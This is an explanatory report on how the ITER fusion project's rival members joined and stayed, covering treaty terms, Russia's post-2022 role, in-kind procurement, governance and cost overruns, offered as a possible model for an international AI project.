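# ITER as a model for a joint international AI project

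## What ITER is, and how rival states joined it and stayed

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building together at Cadarache in southern France. In fusion, the process that powers the sun, light atomic nuclei join into heavier ones and release energy. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which takes a temperature far above what any solid wall could survive. At such temperatures the fuel, a mix of two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, becomes a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. ITER will be the largest tokamak yet, a ring-shaped machine that holds the plasma in place with magnets.

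ITER aims to produce 500 megawatts (MW) of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, in pulses that last about ten minutes according to Fusion Power Associates' *U.S. Rejoins ITER Project* (2003). By comparison, the Joint European Torus, a tokamak in England, averaged 11 MW over five seconds in a result from February 2022. ITER will not generate electricity, which its members leave to later machines. Writers on AI governance cite ITER because the United States, China and Russia are all members, and those three have pooled money and technology in few other projects.

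### From a summit in Geneva to a treaty in Paris

Fusion scientists from the two Cold War blocs were talking to each other long before anyone proposed ITER. In April 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev visited Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and brought Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet nuclear programme. Two years later 5,000 scientists from East and West compared results at a United Nations conference in Geneva, as ITER's *It just isn't like any other kind of research* recounts. In 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed to cooperate on fusion, which led to a joint reactor study called INTOR. It had a steering group, and national teams met in Vienna two to four times a year. But "things started cycling", participants recalled in ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva* (2025), and the teams never got as far as designing a machine.

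The push for ITER came from politicians. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to Ronald Reagan at their first meeting, in Geneva on 19–21 November 1985. The last of many items in their final statement called for "the widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion. Both men wanted something to show that relations were improving, and fusion suited them because the scientists were willing and a working power station was decades off.

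A year later the European Union, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to design a large reactor together. Conceptual design began in 1988, according to the *History* page on ITER's website. From 1992 engineers worked at three sites, in Garching (Germany), Naka (Japan) and San Diego. Splitting the work among them also postponed the decision about where to build the reactor.

The United States, one of the two founding powers, withdrew in 1998 over projected costs and project management, according to AIP's *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (2003). VOA reported that Congress had ordered the exit because it thought the $10 billion design too expensive. Leaving was easy because there was no construction treaty yet and no factory depended on American parts. The other members continued, and in 2001 they approved a smaller, cheaper design. On 30 January 2003, George W. Bush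 announced that the United States would rejoin. China and South Korea joined the same year, and India followed in December 2005.

The choice of a site nearly split the project. The candidates were Clarington in Canada, Vandellòs in Spain, Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in northern Japan. European ministers chose Cadarache in November 2003, and Spain got the headquarters of Europe's procurement agency as compensation, according to ITER's *28 June 2005* (2015). The Canadian group withdrew a month later, leaving Cadarache and Rokkasho. The six members at the time were evenly divided. The United States and South Korea backed Japan, while Russia and China backed France, according to *Fusion site expected to go to France* (2005). The US-led invasion of Iraq earlier in 2003 had added to the tension. Ministers met near Washington just before Christmas and announced that they had "two excellent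 sites", but did not choose between them.

Agreeing on a site took another 18 months. Each camp tried to win over a member of the other, though according to ITER (2025) nobody really wanted a four-to-two majority for a project of this kind. In November 2004 the European side suggested that it could build ITER with China and Russia alone. According to ITER's account, this was "part threat, part actual prospect" and had a sobering effect. On 28 June 2005, in Moscow, the six agreed unanimously on Cadarache.

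Japan did well out of losing. The Ministerial Meeting for ITER's *Joint Paper* (2005) sets out the terms:

- Japan would pay 10% of the construction cost but supply 20% of the parts. The extra tenth came out of Europe's 50%.
- It would fill 20% of the staff posts, against 40% for Europe.
- Europe would back a Japanese candidate for Director-General, and a good number of Council meetings would take place in Japan.
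- Each side would put €339 million into joint fusion projects on Japanese soil, a programme they called the Broader Approach.
- If the reactor planned to follow ITER, known as DEMO, became an international project, Europe would support Japan's bid to host it.

Europe also accepted a voting scheme that would keep it from dominating the Council, the members' governing body. The percentages shifted somewhat once India joined. Europe also agreed to spend a fifth of its own contribution on Japanese industry and to pay half the cost of the Broader Approach. The negotiators could not divide the single reactor or its site, so they traded contracts, posts and research money, which can be split in almost any proportion. It probably helped that Europe had a believable alternative and was willing to pay anyway.

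The seven members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006. The ITER Organization came into existence on 24 October 2007, after all of them had ratified the agreement. It is the central body that designs, assembles and will run the machine.

### What the treaty holds the members to

The Official Journal of the European Union printed the full ITER agreement with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The agreement lasts 35 years, until October 2042, and the ITER Council can extend it by unanimous vote for up to ten more. The last five years are for shutting the machine down, so experiments have to end in 2037 unless the members extend the term or agree on a faster shutdown.

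For the first ten years, no member had a right to leave. Since October 2017, any member may give notice except Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, which signed for Europe and is the host. Membership then ends at the end of the next financial year. Leaving early saves little money, at least on paper, because a member that leaves still owes its full contribution to construction. If it leaves once the machine is running, it also owes its share of the dismantling costs.

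If a state left and refused to pay these debts, the others would have a valid claim but could not take it to any tribunal under the agreement without that state's consent. Article 25 requires the parties to a dispute to consult each other first, and then either can ask the chair of the Council to mediate. The mediator makes a recommendation, and the dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree.

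The ITER agreement has no provision for expelling a member or suspending its rights. Adding one would require an amendment, which the Council must recommend unanimously and every member must ratify, including the one the others wanted to expel. Ending the agreement early also requires the consent of all seven members.

The rules on knowledge are more detailed. Members must support "the widest appropriate dissemination" of what they produce under the agreement, and the ITER Organization must publish scientific results after a reasonable delay for patenting. An annex then treats inventions in two ways, depending on when someone made them:

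- A member or company that invents something in the course of ITER work can own it. The member must give the others a free and irrevocable licence for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them a licence for commercial fusion, on terms no worse than it gives anyone else.
- For technology that a member already had and built into its parts, the same free research licence applies where the machine depends on that technology, but trade secrets are exempt. The ITER Organization may use those secrets to build, run and repair the machine, under a duty of confidentiality. The other members get only a promise of "best efforts" towards a paid licence or a supply of the finished item.

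All these licences survive a member's withdrawal. Leaving ITER therefore does not mean giving back what one has learned there.

Article 20 limits the use of anything generated or received under the agreement to peaceful purposes. It also says that no member has to transfer material, equipment or technology if its own export control laws forbid it. For a project among rivals, this exemption may be the agreement's most important clause on information, because a government could commit to broad sharing in 2006 and still keep the power to withhold particular items later.

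### Russia's place in ITER after February 2022

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, its factories were making essential parts for the reactor. One was poloidal field coil 1, a ring-shaped magnet ten metres wide for the top of the machine, which was due that spring. Russia was also a main supplier of superconducting material for other magnets.

The US government announced on 11 June 2022 that it would "wind down" research ties with Russian state institutions, but it exempted partnerships under binding international agreements. A White House spokesperson pointed out that ITER had "no provision for expulsion of a member state", as Ambrose (2022) reported for the American Physical Society. European governments had cut official scientific ties faster, but EU sanctions against Russia had long contained an explicit exemption for ITER, according to Science|Business'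 *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia* (2022).

The carve-out did not solve the problem of getting parts to France. Leonardo Biagioni, a finance official at Fusion for Energy, the agency that delivers Europe's share of ITER, told a conference in July 2022 that some shipments were "suspended, delayed" because Russian ships could no longer dock in European ports. He expected this to affect the project. An ITER spokesman answered the same day that there had been "remarkably little effect", and that workers in St Petersburg were packing the big magnet for transport. Both were partly right, since the magnet was already late but did eventually leave St Petersburg, as Science|Business reported in an article on the EU's financial auditors. The auditors had warned that Russia's involvement "presents a risk of further delays and increased costs". ITER disputed this too and passed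 on an assurance of "full support" from Moscow, according to Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project*.

The war's effect on ITER's schedule and budget is hard to measure. A European Parliament text on Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's work, puts the effect of inflation on Europe's costs at €144 million (in 2008 prices), but that figure combines the effects of the war and the pandemic. During a visit to Russia in October 2024, ITER's Director-General, Pietro Barabaschi, spoke of a "rough sea", according to AFP's *Fusion project with Russia faces 'rough sea'* (2024). He mentioned administrative trouble and the shipping of components, but said that neither had changed how the project was carrying out its work.

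The question of expelling Russia came up again in May 2025, when three centre-right members of the European Parliament asked what the European Commission would do to end Russia's participation. In *Russia’s involvement in ITER*, Teodorescu Måwe (2025) called Russia's continued full membership "deeply problematic" but granted that excluding one party would endanger the whole project. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed that Russia could not be excluded. He said only Moscow could decide to leave, though its influence was "minimised", according to the summary in Ground News' *EU says it can't kick Russia out of flagship nuclear fusion project*.

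The word "minimised" does not describe the following year very well. In June 2026 the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's best-known nuclear research centre, signed a cooperation agreement with the ITER Organization. A delegation from the institute visited Cadarache on 15 July to discuss joint work on plasma disruptions (sudden losses of control over the plasma) and on training tokamak operators. The next day Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, toured the site with a party of 20, including an official from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation. Falkov called ITER "a unique space of trust", according to ITER (2026).

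The United States and China have also stayed, even as the US government tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Six of the seven members have been free to give notice of withdrawal since October 2017, but all seven remain members. The closest any member came to leaving was in 2014 and 2015, when the US Senate moved to pull the United States out but failed. The treaty gave the United States no right to leave at that time.

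By contrast, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced in June 2022 that it would shut out scientists from Russian institutions once its cooperation agreement with Russia expired in 2024. More than 1,000 Russian scientists were working on its experiments at the time. The break was incomplete, and DiXi Group, a Ukrainian research organization, objects that CERN projects still include scientists with ties to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre near Moscow with links to Russia's arms industry. That institute's director, Grigory Trubnikov, was in Falkov's group at ITER.

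### Whether law, parts or low stakes kept the project together

People who work at ITER see this as a success. On the 2024 visit to Russia, Barabaschi was proud that engineers and scientists from all the members "can still work together", AFP reported. Tim Luce, who heads science and operation at ITER, has said that the fusion community always maintained contact between nations in conflict elsewhere. They are right about the main fact, since Russian, American and European state bodies are still delivering parts to the same building in 2026. Few large technical projects have this kind of cooperation.

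*The unpeaceful atom* (Lapenko, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same record. Lapenko, who works on security at DiXi Group, argues that ITER has become a sanctions exception that serves the aggressor, Russia. Russian institutes help develop advanced magnets, cryogenics and control systems, and several of them also do defence work. ITER's legal immunities as an international organization make sanctions harder to police. DiXi Group wants governments to discuss restricting Russia's role, and wants audits of supplies that involve sanctioned organizations.

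Part of this is well founded. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* reports that Russia built a plant at a Rosatom site in Glazov to make parts for ITER, and that the plant can produce 30 tonnes of superconductor a year. The project has therefore plainly added to the industrial capacity of Rosatom, which DiXi Group counts as part of the Russian military machine. The dependence is also real, and Teodorescu Måwe assumes it in the question. The claim about military use is weaker, because Lapenko lists fields in which ITER know-how could have a second use but names no case in which it reached a weapon.

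Lapenko also argues that the CERN decision proves the obstacle is political will, not law, but concedes that the two organizations are not legally equivalent. That difference weakens the argument considerably. Russia was never a member state of CERN and had only a fixed-term agreement, which CERN let expire. ITER's members would have to break a treaty or persuade Russia to amend it.

The law explains why Russia kept its seat on the Council, but it explains the continued flow of parts and knowledge less fully than officials suggest. Article 20 lets each member withhold whatever its export controls cover, and the EU itself wrote the ITER exemption into its sanctions. Europe therefore had some legal room to try to reduce the exchange of technology while leaving Russia its vote. More likely, Europe continued the exchange because the machine was already half built. By 2022 Russia had almost finished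 the magnet, and ordering another one elsewhere would presumably have cost far more than waiting for it to arrive.

The United States left ITER in 1998 and CERN dropped Russia in 2024, although neither fusion nor particle physics had much direct military value in those years. Low military value is therefore not enough to keep rivals together. In both cases, no long-term treaty prevented the departure and no unfinished machine depended on the partner who left. ITER after 2022 had both the treaty and the machine, so we can't tell from its history which did more to keep the partners together. Russia also wanted to stay, which mattered as much as anything in the treaty because no tribunal could enforce deliveries.

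Low stakes probably did more to bring the rivals together at the beginning. In the 1950s, governments let their fusion scientists share research with each other, but they would never have let their weapons designers do so. It is hard to imagine ITER's seven governments signing the annex on free licences for a technology that decided wars or markets. Alberto Loarte, who heads ITER's science division, describes "a unique lack of rivalry" among fusion programmes.

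That may be changing. Private fusion companies raised $2.83 billion in the year to July 2022, most of it in the United States. On 7 September 2026 Jørgensen came to Cadarache, called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe" and said the EU should be the first in the world to commercialize it, according to ITER's *European Commission visit*. Under the treaty, Russia can also use whatever European companies invent in their work for ITER, free of charge for public research and on ordinary commercial terms for power plants.

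## How the members divide the work, and who can decide

Once the site and the treaty were settled, the members had to turn their shares of the cost into actual work. Europe, as host, pays 5/11 of the construction cost (45.5%), and each of the other six members pays 1/11 (9.1%). The political deal was that Europe would pay 50% and each of the others 10%, which adds up to 110%. The negotiators therefore divided the estimated cost by eleven and made the extra 10% a reserve, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the conclusion, by the Commission* (2006) explains. The members pay into that reserve only if the ITER Council agrees unanimously. Once the machine is running, Europe's share falls, the others' shares rise, and the voting weights that the negotiators drafted in 2006 also change.

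| Member | Construction cost | Votes during construction | Operating cost | Votes during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.5% | 3 | 34% | 6 |
| Japan, United States (each) | 9.1% | 1 | 13% | 3 |
| China, India, Russia, South Korea (each) | 9.1% | 1 | 10% | 2 |

The six non-host members supply about nine-tenths of their construction share as finished parts and systems and one-tenth in cash, according to the ITER Organization. Europe, the host, also provides nearly all the buildings. The members created a currency, the ITER Unit of Account, to add up contributions as different as a magnet and a building. A thousand units (1 kIUA) equal one million US dollars at January 1989 prices. The negotiators valued construction at 3,578 kIUA, so each non-host member's share is about 325 kIUA.

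They assigned these values before anyone had built the parts, and a part normally earns the same credit whatever it costs to build. A member with lower manufacturing costs can therefore spend less to cover its 9.1% share. If a supplier overruns its budget, the member that hired it has to pay the difference.

### How one part gets to France

Each member has a domestic agency, which orders its share of the parts and delivers them. The ITER Organization assigns work to an agency through a contract called a procurement arrangement. One of these, Minihane (2012), in *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01*, covers among other things a laser instrument that the United States is supplying to measure the density of the plasma. The instrument's route to the machine looks like this:

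1. The ITER Organization, which is responsible for the overall design, specifies what the instrument must do and how it must fit with its neighbours.
2. The Director-General and the head of the US agency sign the arrangement. It values the instrument at 1.72 kIUA, or $1.7 million in 1989 prices.
3. The agency completes the design and hires companies or laboratories to build the instrument. It pays them with US government money.
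4. When the work reaches an agreed milestone, the agency sends in evidence and asks for credit. The ITER Organization has 45 days to answer, and silence counts as approval. If it refuses, the agency has 30 days to submit a recovery plan.
5. The agency obtains any export licence and ships the instrument. Europe pays for the last leg, from the port of Marseille. The ITER Organization becomes the owner after a first acceptance check at the site.
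6. ITER's staff test and install the instrument, with free help from American experts. The US agency must repair manufacturing faults for two years, or until the machine makes its first plasma if that comes sooner.

If the agency cannot deliver and the two sides fail to agree on a recovery plan, the ITER Organization may cancel the arrangement, buy the instrument itself and charge the agency for it. But nobody could force the agency to pay, because disputes go through the same consultation and voluntary mediation as any others under the treaty.

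The ITER Organization planned about 140 of these arrangements, according to its *Sharing the ITER pie*, and many depend on one another. Six agencies make the superconducting cable for the largest set of magnets, and two of them, Europe's and Japan's, also wind all of it into coils. Measuring instruments account for less than 5% of ITER's cost but more than 30% of its arrangements, and signing those took more than ten years, from June 2011 to December 2021. Each agency had its own internal procedures, so every signature took "quite a bit of negotiation", an official recalls in the ITER Organization's *Final Procurement Arrangement signed*. The earliest arrangements, from 2007 and 2008, predated most of the project's standard procedures and templates, so in 2013 the ITER Organization began amending them, agency by agency, to match.

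### Why the members pay in parts

Supplying components instead of cash lets a government spend most of its contribution at home. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, has signed about 1,430 contracts with 694 companies and 75 research organizations since 2007, according to its *Highlights 2025*. The report cites an independent study that credits this spending with an average of 5,600 additional full-time jobs a year. A government can presumably also defend a factory order in its national parliament more easily than a transfer to an organization in France.

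The members wanted skills as well as jobs. Having six cable makers instead of two or three made supervision harder, but it gave nearly every member some experience of making superconductors, which any future fusion power station of this type will need. This arrangement led to the plant in Glazov that added to Russia's industrial capacity.

The members could instead have paid cash into a common fund, and the ITER Organization could have used it to buy each part from whichever supplier offered the best combination of price and quality. One company could have made all the sections of the reactor vessel, and the Director-General could have paid for design changes out of a single budget. But the orders would have gone to the countries with the strongest industries, and the other members would have helped pay for the machine without learning how to build it.

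The negotiators' 2006 text recommends that the ITER Organization itself buy whatever needs "strong design integration and/or on-site installation", and it sets money aside for that. This fund covers several items, including the assembly of the machine and its control system, but it comes to only about 11% of the value of the hardware and its assembly. According to Barish (2007), in *How to make big international science projects happen*, physicists planning the International Linear Collider, a proposed particle accelerator, started from ITER's way of valuing contributions but worked towards international governance with central funding.

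Separate agencies also cost money to run. Fusion for Energy's budget for 2007 to 2025 lists €11.3 billion, of which €905 million went on its own administration. Another €2.9 billion, about a quarter of the total, went to the ITER Organization in cash, so Europe pays a larger share in cash than the nine-to-one rule suggests.

### The Council, the Director-General and the agencies

The ITER Council normally meets twice a year. It must be unanimous to appoint a Director-General, set the total budget, change the cost shares or alter the main management structure. On most other questions the members try for consensus and vote if they can't reach it. During construction a decision needs six of the nine votes. Europe has three votes and the other six members have one each, so Europe can block a proposal if one other member joins it. Matters of safety and licensing under French law always need Europe's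 consent.

The Director-General runs the ITER Organization and answers to the French authorities for nuclear safety. The agencies have their own staff and budgets and answer to their own governments. The Director-General can refuse them credit and reject a faulty part, but cannot tell them which supplier to hire or how much to spend. The Director-General also cannot change an arrangement alone, because the agency must sign every amendment.

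This becomes a problem when a design change would help the project as a whole but lose money for one member. Suppose that altering a part costs the agency that makes it €5 million but saves €20 million in assembly, which the members pay for jointly, so the project gains €15 million. If the agency belongs to a non-host member, its government pays the whole €5 million and gets back 1/11 of the saving, about €1.8 million. The government loses about €3.2 million by agreeing, so it has reason to refuse or delay.

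Extra credit can partly offset this. The ITER Organization adjusts credit values each year, partly to reflect additional investment that approved changes require. But the agency can't pay a supplier with credit. It still has to get the money from its own government, perhaps in a year when the budget is already fixed.

### The vacuum vessel

The vacuum vessel is the steel chamber in which fusion will take place, and it is also the first safety barrier around the radioactive material inside. It consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors, each weighing 440 tonnes, which welders have to join into a ring. The 2006 allocation gave Europe 80% of the main vessel (roughly seven sectors) and South Korea 20% (roughly two). India got the shielding, and Russia and South Korea shared the ports, which are the openings for instruments and heating equipment. The negotiators saw the danger in dividing the work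 this way. Because the vessel is important for safety, they recommended that its makers work under a prime contractor or as a consortium.

In 2016 South Korea took over two of Europe's vacuum vessel sectors, which left Europe with five and South Korea with four. The Council can approve such a swap only if the members concerned consent and the overall cost shares stay the same. South Korea delivered its first sector in 2020 and its last in November 2024. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that Europe's final sector had reached Cadarache by early October 2026, 16 years after manufacturing began, and that it was the last large component of the machine.

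Each sector contains more than 1.6 kilometres of welds and must match its design to within a few millimetres. Before a sector goes into the reactor pit, crews combine it with two magnet coils and a piece of the thermal shield, a layer of cooled panels that keeps heat away from the superconducting magnets. The module weighs 1,100 tonnes and contains parts from several members.

Crews lowered the first module into the pit in May 2022. *The ITER project progress* (Becoulet, 2025) reports that the edges where neighbouring sectors meet deviated from their intended shape, and that ITER's engineers concluded that welding them in place would be too difficult. The engineers also found leaks in the thermal shield's cooling pipes, where chloride had corroded the steel. Crews had to remove the module and take it apart to reach the faults.

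There is little evidence that the division of labour caused these two problems. The thermal shield's pipes corroded even though South Korea was the only member assigned to make the shield. Having two manufacturers certainly made it harder to match the edges of the vessel, but welding can distort a steel wedge of this size in any factory. The division of labour did mean that faults in one member's parts delayed the use of other members' parts. Europe and Japan had made sound magnet coils, but these could not go into the machine until a sector and a shield from South Korea had been repaired.

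By February 2025 engineers had finished repairing two sectors, one at its European factory and one at ITER. They were repairing two more and about to start on a fifth, while the other four were still in production. On the thermal shield, they replaced the corroded pipes and shaved two millimetres off the panels to remove any metal that might corrode later. They also polished the surface instead of coating it with silver again, and ordered at least three new sections as a precaution. Under the new assembly plan, crews will weld all nine sectors together at the same time instead of in groups of three. By the end of 2025 three of the nine modules were in the pit.

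### The diagnosis of 2013–2015 and what ITER changed

Robert Iotti criticized this system in 2015, while he chaired the ITER Council. In *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?*, he listed what a project of this kind needs before it starts: a complete design, strong systems engineering based on agreed requirements, an experienced organization with management systems in place, a cost estimate backed by industry, and someone in charge. ITER lacked many of these. Its staff were still finishing the design while they built an organization from nothing, and the original cost estimate was not based on what manufacturers would charge.

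On the last condition, Iotti said that the Director-General was in theory responsible for everything but could not control the agencies' work, and that any agency could in effect block the Director-General's decisions. There was also no effective way to settle disputes between them. Iotti concluded that ITER was "not really managed" and amounted to "a loose collaboration of competing interests".

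Iotti still defended the model, arguing that ITER would have been in far better shape if the conditions had been in place at the beginning. This is convincing for the design and the cost estimate, which a future project could finish before it signs anything, but less so for the person in charge. The Director-General has little authority because the members chose to fund the project through agencies that have their own budgets and answer to national governments.

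The ITER treaty requires the Council to appoint an independent assessor every two years to review the project's management. The 2013 assessment, led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, recommended replacing the Director-General sooner than planned and cutting the number of senior managers. It also recommended strengthening systems engineering and aligning the agencies' interests with those of the whole project.

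Bernard Bigot, a French research administrator, became Director-General in March 2015. He created a board where the Director-General and the heads of the seven agencies could settle problems together, and formed joint teams from the ITER Organization and the agencies for critical parts of the machine, including the vessel. A new reserve fund gave the Director-General money to pay for design changes, so that one member would not have to bear the cost of a change that helped everyone. South Korea took over the two European sectors the following year.

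All of this happened within the existing treaty. The Director-General got money and a regular meeting with the agencies, but no power to give them orders. It is hard to say how much the reforms achieved, because so much else changed afterwards. They did not prevent the faults in the vessel and the thermal shield, which came to light years later. More recent results are better. In 2024 ITER completed 99% of its scheduled work at a lower cost than planned, according to Becoulet. In November 2025 the Council described the project as "somewhat ahead of schedule", according to Evroux's *Nuclear fusion*. These results are little help in judging ITER against its original promises, because it drew up a new plan with later dates in 2024.

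Fusion for Energy also reports that it met 91% of its milestones in 2025, its best result so far. However, the EU's auditors warned in November 2025 that changes to ITER's scope and milestones had increased the agency's legal, technical and financial risks, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* (2025). The European Commission issued an interim evaluation of the agency on 1 October 2026, listed in InfoEUROPA's *Evaluación intermedia Empresa Común Europea para el ITER* (2026) as COM(2026) 528. For anyone considering copying the agency model, that evaluation is worth reading alongside the agency's own figures.

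## How ITER set its costs and dates, and how far it missed them

When the members signed the ITER Agreement in 2006, they expected to build the machine for €5.9 billion and start it in 2016, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026). They have since replaced that plan three times. ITER calls each plan a baseline, and managers measure progress against its scope, cost and dates. The headline milestone of the earlier plans was first plasma, when the machine first makes a plasma. ITER's main goal comes later, when it runs on deuterium and tritium.

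Europe's costs are the easiest to follow from one plan to the next. In the table, its figures from 2010 on are in 2008 prices, and its 2006 figure is simply 45.5% of the total.

| Plan | Estimated construction cost | First plasma | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | €5.9 billion in total, about €2.7 billion for Europe | 2016 | – |
| 2010 | €6.6 billion for Europe | 2019 | 2027 |
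| 2016 | about €20 billion in total, €12 billion for Europe | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | €16 billion for Europe | replaced by a research phase from 2034 | 2039 |

ITER pushed back its planned date for first plasma by three years in 2010 and by another six in 2016. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives 2018 as the original date, but that was probably an interim target. The 2024 plan has no equivalent milestone, so the start of deuterium-tritium operation is a fairer measure. ITER pushed that date back by eight years in 2016 and by four more in 2024. Its main experiments were still 15 years away in 2024, compared with 17 in 2010.

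Europe's construction cost rose by more than €5 billion, or 82%, between the 2010 estimate and 2018 (Research Professional News, 2018). By the end of 2025 it was 2.4 times the 2010 figure, after inflation.

### Why no single total exists

Estimates of the whole project's cost differ by a factor of about three. Evroux, writing for the European Parliament's research service in 2026, gives €18–22 billion for construction. Leonardo Biagioni of Fusion for Energy put the "total budget to date" at €35–40 billion in 2022, according to Science|Business. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated construction at $65 billion, about three times the ITER Organization's figure. The ITER Organization rejected the US estimate.

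The most detailed estimate covers Europe alone. Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026) puts everything the agency has to deliver at €27.6 billion in 2025 prices:

- €23.3 billion for building ITER
- €2.5 billion for operating it until 2042
- €0.6 billion for later costs such as spare parts and dismantling
- €1.1 billion for the joint projects with Japan and a planned facility for testing fusion materials

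In 2008 prices the same list comes to €19.0 billion, so the choice of price year alone changes the figure by almost half.

Europe's construction bill is therefore higher than the top of Evroux's range for all seven members together, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. Evroux's range is probably in older prices, and it may value the members' parts at less than their governments paid. This is hard to check because the credits members earn for their parts are fixed, so they can't be used to work out what the seven governments have spent.

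Scaling up from one member's costs probably overstates the total cost of ITER. If €23.3 billion pays for 45.5% of the project, the whole would cost about €51 billion, or €35 billion in 2008 prices. Starting from a member with more expensive suppliers would give a higher total, which is one way to arrive at a number like the American one. The method assumes that every member pays European or American prices, and factories in China and India are probably cheaper. Europe also pays for things the others don't, including the buildings and the transport of everyone's parts from the port. France pays a fifth of Europe's construction share, as much as a full non-host member contributes.

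Even Europe's estimate excludes the ITER Organization's operating costs after 2042, although the current plan runs to 2059. It also excludes part of the maintenance and waste facilities for the later deuterium-tritium experiments, and a building that ITER may need for decommissioning. It assumes that the ITER Organization will pay for future design changes. According to the accounts, such changes have been "a major problem" and nobody can reduce them to zero.

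### The 2024 plan

Under the 2016 plan, ITER would have produced its first plasma at the end of 2025, with much of the machine still missing. This brief test, at a current of 100 kiloamperes, is what Becoulet calls "symbolic". Crews would then have spent years installing the remaining parts, and ITER would have reached full current in 2033.

By 2024 the repairs had delayed assembly long enough for many of the missing parts to become available, so ITER's managers decided to build a more complete machine before switching it on. Research will now begin in 2034 and last 27 months, with plasma currents of up to 15 megaamperes, 150 times the current planned for the old test. The first experiments will use ordinary hydrogen and deuterium, and fusion between deuterium nuclei is planned for 2035. The magnets should reach full energy in 2036, three years later than under the old plan.

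This sequence is scientifically better. Engineers can test the magnets, the control system and the protection against plasma disruptions at full current before installing the final inner wall. In the first deuterium-tritium phase, from 2039, ITER will aim for ten times as much fusion power as heating power, for 300 to 500 seconds at a time. This phase will expose the machine to only about 1% of its lifetime neutron dose. ITER can then use the results to support its safety case for full operation.

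World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* reports ITER's position that the two plans cannot be directly compared. That is fair for first plasma, because the new plan starts operation later but with a more demanding first stage. It is less convincing for deuterium-tritium operation, which is in both plans and is now planned for four years later than promised in 2016.

The changes are also expensive. ITER will make the inner wall of tungsten instead of beryllium, which is toxic. The heavier metal requires more heating power, so ITER will add 48 gyrotrons, which heat the plasma with microwaves. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found that Europe's estimated obligations had risen from €21.6 billion to €25.8 billion during 2024, both in 2024 prices. The new plan was the main reason for the increase. Part of the rise was overdue, because a year earlier Fusion for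 Energy was still using milestones and cost assumptions from 2016. According to Science|Business, the agency replied that tungsten and a redesign of the buildings for radioactive components would simplify the safety case and reduce some other costs.

The members have accepted the plan only in part. In June 2024 the ITER Council let the project use it as a working plan, "without prejudice" to the overall cost, but did not formally approve it. According to ITER (2025), the Council said a year later that work would continue under the plan's first phase, which lasts until the end of 2028. Fusion for Energy's accounts mention an updated overall project cost that the Council approved at the same meeting, but still describe the cost proposal for the 2024 plan as unapproved.

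Even if the Council extends the ITER Agreement by the full ten years, a project that ends in 2059 would outlast it by about seven years, so the members would have to amend the treaty or finish early. The French decree that authorizes the reactor also requires it to be operating before April 2037, less than three and a half years after research is due to start. The auditors warned that the members might refuse to extend the agreement, that Europe might not be able to finance its higher contributions, and that other countries' fusion projects might make ITER less relevant. The EU has already cut Fusion for Energy's budget for 2021 to 2027 by €1.05 billion, or 19%.

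### What caused the delays

Becoulet's presentation lists late deliveries, quality problems, "issues with regulator", the pandemic and "unrealistic plans". The order of events suggests that the unrealistic plans did the most damage. By 2016, before crews had assembled a single module and four years before the pandemic, ITER had already postponed first plasma by nine years. The most likely explanation for that delay is the unfinished design and weak cost estimate that Iotti criticized in 2015.

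The 2016 dates were unrealistic too. In October 2023 Barabaschi said that ITER would have missed its 2025 target even without the defects and the pandemic, according to World Nuclear News.

The faults in the vessel and the thermal shield then delayed assembly by about three more years. ITER's *A “record performance” brings assembly back on track* reports that crews took the first module out of the pit 14 months after installing it. They put it back in June 2025.

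In January 2022, before that first installation, France's nuclear safety authority refused to let ITER start welding the vessel together. It wanted more evidence on radiation shielding, on whether the foundations could carry the machine's weight, and on how crews would join sectors that did not fit properly. This hold would have delayed ITER on its own, but the sectors also had to be repaired before they could be welded. The two delays overlapped, so adding them together would count some months twice. Relations with the regulator have since improved. In June 2026 the ITER Council welcomed the regulator's agreement to exempt the vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which should save time and money, according to ITER (2026).

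The pandemic closed factories and slowed deliveries, but it caused little of the rise in cost. Fusion for Energy estimates that inflation from the pandemic and the war in Ukraine added €224 million (in 2008 prices) to its costs. That is about 1% of its total estimate, although it does not include the cost of lost time.

### Progress since 2024

ITER's managers track the new plan with two standard measures. The schedule performance index is the planned value of the work completed divided by the planned value of the work due by then. The cost performance index is the planned value of the completed work divided by its actual cost. If a year's plan contains €100 million of work, and crews complete €99 million of it but spend only €87 million, the schedule index is 0.99, slightly behind plan, and the cost index is 1.14, well under budget.

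Becoulet's presentation in February 2025 gave those indices for 2024. Nine months later, the Council reported that both indices had been above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025 (ITER 2025). ITER may have revised the 2024 figure or combined the two years. The gap is too small to matter much. The Council's June 2026 statement praised the project's progress but gave no index figures.

A score near 1.0 against the plan ITER reset in 2024 is useful evidence only that ITER can now predict its work a year or two ahead. It is little help in judging whether 2039 is realistic, because most of the difficult work before that date has not started. The index also adds up work across the whole project, so good progress on easy tasks can hide a delay to a task on which everything else depends.

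The vessel modules are a better test because they are physical objects and the rest of the schedule depends on them. Crews took 18 months to assemble the first one in 2021 and 2022. After the repairs, they installed a module in April 2025 and another in June, about six weeks ahead of the new plan. The sixth was in place on 28 July 2026, almost six months ahead of that plan, according to ITER (2026).

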